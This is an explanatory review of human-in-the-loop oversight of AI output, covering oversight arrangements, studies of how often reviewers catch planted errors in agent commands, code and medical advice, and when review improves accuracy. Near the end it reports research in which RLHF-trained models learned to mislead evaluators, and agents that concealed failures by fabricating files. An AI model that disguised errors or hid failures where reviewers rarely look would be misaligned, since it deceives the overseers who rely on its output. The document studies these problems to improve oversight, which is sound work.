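# Human review of AI output: whether it works, what it offers and what it risks

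## What is human-in-the-loop review, and what is it meant to achieve?

In human-in-the-loop review, a person examines an AI output and must approve, correct or reject it before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs a scan report that an AI system drafted, or a programmer approves a command before a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software over many steps) executes it. Organisations use it to catch AI systems' mistakes. Some laws require human oversight where mistakes could do serious harm, as the EU's AI Act does for the systems it classes as high-risk.

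People also use the phrase more loosely. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), applies it to systems in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. The European Commission's ethics guidelines, as summarised in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define it as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". This is much weaker than a duty to approve, since a person may be able to intervene but never do so.

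### In, on and over the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes human review arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect without the person, the person is in the loop. If the system goes ahead by default and the person can stop or change what it does, the person is on the loop.

Suppose an office uses an AI system to write letters to customers. It could hold each letter until a clerk clicks "approve", or send each letter at noon unless the clerk stops it. The clerk's screen might look the same either way, but if the clerk goes home sick, the first set-up sends no letters and the second sends all of them. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role differs in kind between the two, whereas an older scale of automation levels puts them on neighbouring steps and so treats the second as giving the machine only slightly more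 authority.

A person over the loop sets the system's objectives and looks at overall results, such as a monthly error rate. This can change how the system handles future cases, but it can't stop a letter that has already gone out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes how each arrangement typically fails. People in the loop start to rubber-stamp when the volume is high, people on the loop stop paying attention, and people over the loop find out late that the system has harmed someone.

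One system can combine these forms of oversight. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes (in the loop) and picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop). In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to step in, though a person may have adjusted the braking settings beforehand. Coding agents show a similar mix. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of a public collection of "loops", set-ups that let an agent work without step-by-step prompting. Approval was mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or in a live system. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that in-the-loop is the default today, but many expected to move to on-the-loop as they gain confidence in the systems, so the share of loops with human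 approval may well fall.

### One draft, four outcomes

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report for a particular patient. Suppose the patient has had a head scan because the doctors suspect bleeding in the brain. The AI system drafts a report from the scan, and the draft waits in a queue. The radiologist compares the draft with the scan, then signs the draft, edits it, or discards it and writes her own. The emergency doctor sees a report only after she has finished.

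The draft is either correct or wrong, and the radiologist either keeps it or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Reviewer accepts the draft | Reviewer changes or rejects the draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft is correct** | Correct output accepted | Wrong override |
| **Draft is wrong** | Escaped error | Error caught |

An escaped error is one that passes review and reaches use. A wrong override occurs when a reviewer changes or rejects a correct output. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches.

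As an invented example, suppose the system drafts 1,000 reports and 50 are wrong. If the radiologist catches 40 of them, her detection rate is 80% and 10 errors escape. If she also spoils 19 of the 950 correct drafts, 29 wrong reports reach the emergency doctors, assuming she repaired every error she caught. That is fewer than the 50 they would have received without her, but nearly three times the 10 she missed. The detection rate doesn't include the drafts she spoiled. A radiologist who rejected every draft would have a detection rate of 100% but be no use as a reviewer. Catching more errors usually means raising more false alarms too, a trade-off that *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes for classifiers in general.

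Over-reliance means accepting AI output more often, or with less checking, than its reliability justifies, so it depends on the system as well as the person. For example, skimming an AI's drafts is over-reliance if one in twenty is wrong, but might be sensible if only one in a million is.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. It is one cause of over-reliance and leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following bad advice, as when a radiologist signs an AI-drafted report of a bleed even though the scan in front of her shows none. An error of omission is missing something the machine did not flag, as when the draft mentions only one of two bleeds and she checks that one without searching the rest of the scan. Omissions are hard to catch when reviewing any document because nothing in the text indicates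 what is missing.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that reviewers also override accurate outputs when they trust a system too little or are too confident in themselves. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious would therefore lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs, but might also lead them to override more accurate ones.

### Where the practice comes from

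*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to three traditions, each of which gave the person a different job.

In aviation and process control (running chemical plants, power stations and the like), the person was there to prevent harm. An autopilot or control computer did the routine work while a pilot or operator watched and took over if something went wrong. By the test above, this is mostly on-the-loop work.

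In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human's role was to authorise attacks. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by whether a human must start the attack (in the loop), can abort it (on the loop) or has no part in it (out of the loop). Baum and Laux observe that this distinction bears directly on whether a use of force is lawful. One defence practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked under a national law that makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, which rules out on-the-loop deployment however good the technology gets.

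In machine learning, the role of the human in the loop was to supply data. In active learning, for example, the system picks the training examples it is most uncertain about, and a person labels them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that with today's AI agents, the same user now has all three jobs: preventing harm, authorising actions and possibly helping to train the next model through her responses. These jobs require different standards of care. A few mistakes are acceptable when someone labels ten thousand pictures, but not when someone authorises a missile launch.

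### Bainbridge's argument

Process control also produced the best-known argument that a human monitor is a weak safeguard. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) describes plants where a computer handles normal operation and a human operator stands by for trouble. Designers of these plants tend to see the operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

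Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. In Bainbridge's example, an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. A former expert who has only been watching may now perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that. Because operators take over when something is wrong, they need more skill than average, but lack of practice has left them with less.

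Monitoring is no easier, since vigilance experiments had already shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

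The computer decides faster than the operator and takes more factors into account, so she cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why she should have the final decision. Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible, and also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they give their operators the least practice.

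The half-hour limit applies less directly to people who review AI drafts, because it concerns watching a display on which almost nothing happens, and a reviewer has something new to read each time. The impossible-task argument is strong when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again, and review may then save no effort at all. Some output is much easier to check than to produce, which weakens the argument. For example, anyone can look up whether a court case cited in a draft exists. Bainbridge mentions an experiment by Ephrath in which computer help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. The point about skill seems to carry over best. A radiologist who only ever signs drafts gets little practice at writing reports, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that the skills of people who rely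 on AI fade.

### What reviewers are supposed to add

Organisations put a person in the loop because they hope the person will supply what the machine lacks. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that regulators might have in mind for a human in the loop, including slowing decisions down and preserving jobs, and complain that policymakers rarely specify which they want.

A human reviewer's most obvious role is to correct mistakes, often by knowing the context. Crootof and colleagues imagine a system that calculates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. This assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows the patient can adjust the estimate.

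Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations made with no human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. This suggests that the reviewers helped, though the cases they reviewed may have differed from the others, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for fraud accusations.

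Reviewers are also supposed to bring judgement about values. Sterz and colleagues report the hope that people are better than AI systems at weighing ethical considerations and social norms, and at judging unusual cases. A judge, for example, can take account of mitigating facts that a sentencing formula leaves out. But a formula treats like cases alike, and Crootof and colleagues warn that a reviewer who tailors every decision to the individual case loses that consistency.

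Human review is also meant to make a person answerable for the result. A patient or a defendant can ask a human reviewer for reasons, and an institution can hold that reviewer to account. This means little unless the reviewer understands the decision. Otherwise, as Crootof and colleagues put it, the explanation is little more than a "post hoc rationalization".

Finally, a reviewer's corrections can be used to train the model, since each edit to a draft is an example of what the system should have written. But if reviewers approve drafts without reading them, the errors they let through go into the training data as examples of good work. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop of this kind, in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

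### What meaningful review needs

Having a person in the loop is not enough to secure these benefits. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging any of them, is in the loop but oversees nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that relying on people to catch errors assumes that the defects will be obvious and that reviewers will have the time, tools and authority to act.

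Whether a reviewer can see an error depends on the information she has. A radiologist who gets a draft report without the scan can correct little beyond its grammar. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves only an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. The consequences can be severe, as in the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Crootof and colleagues recount that the instruments showed a valve as closed when it was open, and that no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff then took actions that uncovered the core.

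Performance targets can take away the time reviewers need. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many staff processed notices without proper review. The EDPS treats this mainly as a problem of motive, since the staff had the power and the understanding to stop a bad notice. Sterz and colleagues likewise treat "fitting intentions" (wanting to reduce the risk) as a separate requirement. A volume target seems to reduce both time and motivation, because staff have less time for each notice and can see that their employer values volume.

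Reviewers can have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers were allowed to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, and advisers were also short of time and training.

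An organisation can test whether its reviewers have this authority and use it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an AI agent whose approvals are a formality as more autonomous than its policy states, and recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A rejection rate near zero could mean that the AI system is excellent or that nobody dares to refuse. The same paper describes how to find out by giving reviewers harmless proposals that contain a material error, blocking those proposals from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers stop.

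## How often do reviewers catch the errors in AI output?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of reviewers that used planted errors. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can require the user's permission before running each command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

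Only 143 testers refused the command, or 13.6%. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier (an AI model that decides which actions to block) reviews commands instead of the user. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, so letting either one veto each command would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier did alone. Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

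Anthropic's usage data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The 97% proves little by itself because most requests are for safe, routine commands. Part of the gap may come from what users can see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, whereas plans and previews of file edits give much more information. A developer may also reject a sound plan because she prefers a different design, so the 39% is not a detection rate.

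Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, which probably made them less careful than a developer with a live database, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers wrongly overrode the AI by refusing safe commands. A developer guarding her own work may well do better than 13.6%, but she would need more than six times that rate to match the classifier.

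Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode, and their choice may depend on how risky the work is.

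The classifier's 89% also comes from staged commands. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work. The post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. In August 2026 the company still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on). That advice makes sense only if people pay much closer attention when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

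### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that are harder to find than a dangerous command, which is visible in the request. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or made the code fail on an unusual input. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

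Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. The detection rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Programming skill helped, with the seven advanced programmers catching 57% and the six beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

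Developers who review generated code carefully may still approve an agent's actions with little scrutiny. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing about the danger does not seem to be enough to make people check actions closely.

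### Doctors given wrong advice

Experiments with doctors are a harder test of the idea that reviewers fail because they lack expertise. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two, with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, for both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

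In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the researchers took 50, the difference, as the correct rating for both groups. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
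| **Experiment 1:** average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Experiment 2:** share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| **Experiment 2:** average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from 44% of the patients in the "less sensitive" group. In the second, they concluded that a useless drug worked. The AI labels explain the gap of about 20 points between the two groups, but only part of that second mistake, since people tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway.

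The physicians had less information than they would in a clinic. They had no patient histories, and nobody told them whether the AI system had passed any tests, so many may have assumed that it had. The experiments also had no group that received labels from a human. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistake when the researchers didn't say the labels came from an AI. The physicians may therefore have been trusting labels in general, rather than AI labels in particular.

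*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that used more realistic material. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

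Physicians whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose advice had none. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given errors had the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the harm in the other three was probably about twice as large. Some physicians may also have avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it.

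A follow-up trial suggests that physicians can do better if something directs their attention to doubtful cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

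### Anchoring on the first answer

One cause of these misses is anchoring. People who see an answer before they have formed their own tend to stay close to it. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each, with diagnostic advice that was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some physicians believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. Physicians did much worse when the advice was wrong, and about equally badly whichever source they believed it came from.

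The radiologists in the study rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, but this did not make their diagnoses more accurate. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a proposed diagnosis leads physicians to look for features that fit it. They also note that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice after first looking at a case themselves, whereas an AI suggestion may arrive before they have looked.

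Experience weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Correct suggestions presumably raised the scores, so the drop in each group overstates how much wrong suggestions reduced accuracy compared with no suggestion.

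### Fluent text taken as a sign of accuracy

People who give confident, well-organised answers often know the subject, but language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so these qualities are a misleading sign of accuracy in AI output. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

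It is less clear how many errors reviewers miss because the output is fluent. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this effect a plausible concern that none of the clinical studies it identified had tested directly. A direct test would show reviewers the same error in both polished and clumsy wording, which the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan did not do. Fluency can't be the only cause of missed errors, because the mammogram readers went badly wrong when given a suggested category and no persuasive prose.

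Other signs of quality can mislead in a similar way. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, defective code came with a passing result from the automatic checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work that listed the task's requirements and used green ticks to mark them as met. Users became more confident, especially when they were wrong, and the paper suggests that ticks beside requirements the agent had not met may have contributed.

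### Rare errors

Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blasts" and other cells. When 10% of the pictures showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. When half did, students missed a smaller share but raised more false alarms. The misses were partly reasonable, because the students knew the proportions, and if only one cell in ten is a blast, a doubtful-looking cell is probably not one.

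A field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling site isolated the effect of expectation. Everyone saw unlabelled pictures, 20% of which showed blast cells, mixed with pictures on which they got feedback. The researchers varied the share of blast cells among the feedback pictures. People whose feedback pictures were half blast cells missed fewer blast cells in the unlabelled pictures than people whose feedback pictures were only 20% blast cells. The unlabelled pictures were equally difficult for both groups, but the first group had learned to expect more blast cells.

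Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer, which could cancel out some or all of the benefit of a better AI system. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month and reviewers catch 80%, so they miss 20. A new version makes only 50 errors, but reviewers catch just half of them and miss 25.

Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote may not help either. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability p, the majority catches it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. Epping and colleagues saw this with the rarest blasts, which a majority vote of seven students missed more often than a single student did. Letting any one reviewer block an output would avoid this problem but would also lead to more wrong overrides.

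The permission studies fit the same pattern, with reviewers refusing a smaller share of dangerous requests when those were rarer. In Anthropic's test, each tester saw one dangerous command among many safe ones, and 13.6% refused it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of the requests were unsafe, and volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of those. The two studies differed in other ways too, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

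### Fatigue

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study may be due to approval fatigue, but it could have other causes. A tester who sees fifty harmless requests gets tired, but she also comes to expect harmless requests, which is the effect of rarity again. Testers who click quickly also get through more requests, so those who met the dangerous command late may already have been hastier. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared.

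Behavior outside the laboratory is better evidence that constant requests wear people down. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

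Repeated approval is easy to misread as trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, argues that it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A company that relaxed its checks because users kept approving could therefore be relying on approvals that users gave only because they were tired.

Attention can also lapse too quickly for fatigue to be the reason. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall, people who had already seen a visible failure did no better than people who hadn't. Participants improved over the session, from catching 28% of silent defects in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their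 first results. Six tasks are probably too few for fatigue to build up, but the improvement suggests that feedback can outweigh it over a short period.

### When approvals train the model

If developers use reviewers' approvals to train a model, its errors can change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the model produce more of what they approved. If reviewers approve some wrong answers because they look right, training rewards those answers as much as correct ones.

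Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of obvious errors and 10% of hidden ones. If a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 with obvious errors and 40 with hidden ones, she catches 58 and misses 42. Training then discourages the kind of answer she rejected. If the model learns to get the 60 obvious cases right, only the 40 hidden errors remain, and she misses 36. But if it learns to disguise those 60 errors instead, all 100 are hidden, and she misses 90. Her rejections fall from 58 to 4 in the first case and to 10 in the second, so a developer looking only at approvals would see an improvement in both.

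In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators approved more of a model's answers after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the answers had not become more correct. On question answering, the share of answers that evaluators misjudged rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, and with a more general reward it rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. On programming tasks it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. These rates include correct answers that evaluators rejected, but evaluators also accepted substantially more wrong answers. Models trained on a better reward signal misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded.

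The experiment is from 2024, so we can infer little about today's models from its percentages. Epping and colleagues have since tested a simpler form of the problem, in which a model copies its reviewers' mistakes. They trained image classifiers on labels that missed 28% of blasts, and the classifiers missed 24%, reproducing most of the human error. Training didn't reward the classifiers for misleading anyone, so this doesn't test whether training on approval teaches a model to hide its errors.

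Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent trained on the approvals of tired users could learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, because those are easy to approve. They also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. They do not show that approval training caused this behaviour, but an agent that had learned which work its user never opens could hide failures there.

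### What reviewers could see when they caught errors

Reviewers do catch serious errors, and they catch more when they can see the relevant evidence. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send the auditor that file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

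The researchers assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four displays. With a short description of the action, reviewers stopped 45% of unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps raised it to 68%. The fourth display used the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment contained data from raw invoice rows. Reviewers who saw it stopped 76%, though the improvement over the plain log was small enough to be due to chance. The extra information also led reviewers to stop more safe requests by mistake, from 8% with the short description to 14% with the fullest display.

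Reviewers do not always use the evidence available to them. All participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study could read the code and the requirements and run their own tests. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Participants who missed defects often ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

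The same was true of the chest X-rays. In Gaube and colleagues' study, 28% of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28% got both cases wrong. All of them had the X-ray and a short description of the patient. In one difficult case, the researchers thought adjusting the contrast and magnifying the image would have revealed the correct diagnosis, but a radiologist had to think of doing so.

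Reviewers can also draw on knowledge that isn't on the screen. Anthropic's collection of 52 real dangerous actions includes some that its employees refused when the agent asked for approval. The company doesn't report how many similar actions employees approved, so we can't calculate a detection rate. In one case from its incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job whose name looked closest. A hired tester would have little reason to object to the deletion, but the user might recognise at once that the job belonged to a colleague.

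## Is reviewed output better than the AI's output alone?

A reviewer improves an AI system's output only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Let a be the probability that an output is correct, d the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she spoils. After review, the correct outputs are the ones that were right and that she left right, a(1 − f), plus the ones that were wrong and that she corrected, (1 − a)d. So the accuracy after review is:

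a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

Without review it would be a. Review therefore helps only if (1 − a)d is greater than af.

The value of d can be lower than the detection rate, because a reviewer may spot an error and replace it with another. Similarly, f can be lower than the rate of wrong overrides. For example, a radiologist who discards a correct draft may write an equally correct report herself, which takes extra time but does not reduce accuracy.

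Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the errors (d = 0.5) and spoils 3% of the correct outputs (f = 0.03). If the AI system is right 80% of the time, then 200 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. She corrects 100 of those and spoils 24 of the other 800, so accuracy rises by 7.6 percentage points, to 87.6%. If the system is right 95% of the time, 50 outputs are wrong. She corrects 25 and spoils 28.5 on average, so accuracy falls by 0.35 points, to 94.65%. Her rates are the same in both cases, but the more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil.

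### Why a better AI needs a more careful reviewer

The condition for review to help can also be written as d/f > a/(1 − a). In words, the reviewer's rate of correcting errors, divided by her rate of spoiling correct outputs, must exceed the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. That number rises quickly as the AI system improves:

| AI accuracy | Correct outputs per wrong output | Highest f at which review breaks even, if d = 0.5 |
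|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.05% |

The reviewer in the example has a ratio of about 17, so she stops being useful once the system is right more than about 94.3% of the time.

In practice, d and f also change as the system improves. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that very accurate output can therefore cost more to check than less accurate output. But people who expect few errors also raise fewer false alarms, so f should fall too, and the net effect depends on which falls faster. If a reviewer approves everything, d and f are both zero and accuracy is unchanged.

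Human review can make output less accurate than the AI's alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true, with the help of verdicts from a fictitious AI system. For some participants, the verdicts were right 89% of the time, and the researchers told them so. These participants' final judgments were still less accurate than the verdicts. People disagreed with the AI system more when it was more confident, especially if it had called an account a lie.

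Laypeople detect lies at about the rate of chance, so the participants could contribute little. They also overestimated their ability, and the researchers suggest that people are reluctant to accuse someone of lying. In an earlier study by two of the same researchers, a system was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance when people could overrule it.

Showing a careful but imperfect reviewer fewer correct outputs can improve the result. Suppose the system that is right 95% of the time marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as doubtful, and 40 of its 50 errors are among them. If the same reviewer checks only those 100, she corrects 20 errors and spoils about two correct outputs. Accuracy rises to 96.8%, whereas it fell when she checked everything.

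This works only if the system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show mathematically that an AI system can lead to better final decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence is more informative. This doesn't hold when the person is only guessing, because she should then always defer to the AI.

A language model's confidence does not always indicate whether its answer is right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to people recruited online. The questions tested knowledge, fact-checking, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the people, by majority vote, got 49.9%. The best method for choosing between the two answers by confidence got only 69.3%,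 partly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Even a perfect method could have gained only about nine points, because the people correctly answered less than a third of the questions the model got wrong, or 8.9% of all the questions. But the participants weren't experts, and some questions were hard even for specialists, so professionals reviewing work in their own field might correct a much larger share of the model's errors.

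### What the experiments show on average

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). It combines 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Each effect size is one measured difference in performance, and a single experiment can produce several.

The meta-analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points. Dividing by the standard deviation puts accuracy, speed and writing quality on a common scale, but it also means g can't be used directly in the accuracy formula.

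On average, people did better on the tasks with AI than without it, a gain called augmentation (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, so synergy was negative (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

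The same researchers had found this pattern in an earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a g of 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the 2024 result may not apply to current systems. The researchers' newer analysis partly addresses this concern, because it covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies. But peer-reviewed papers take time to appear, so many of those studies presumably tested models much weaker than today's.

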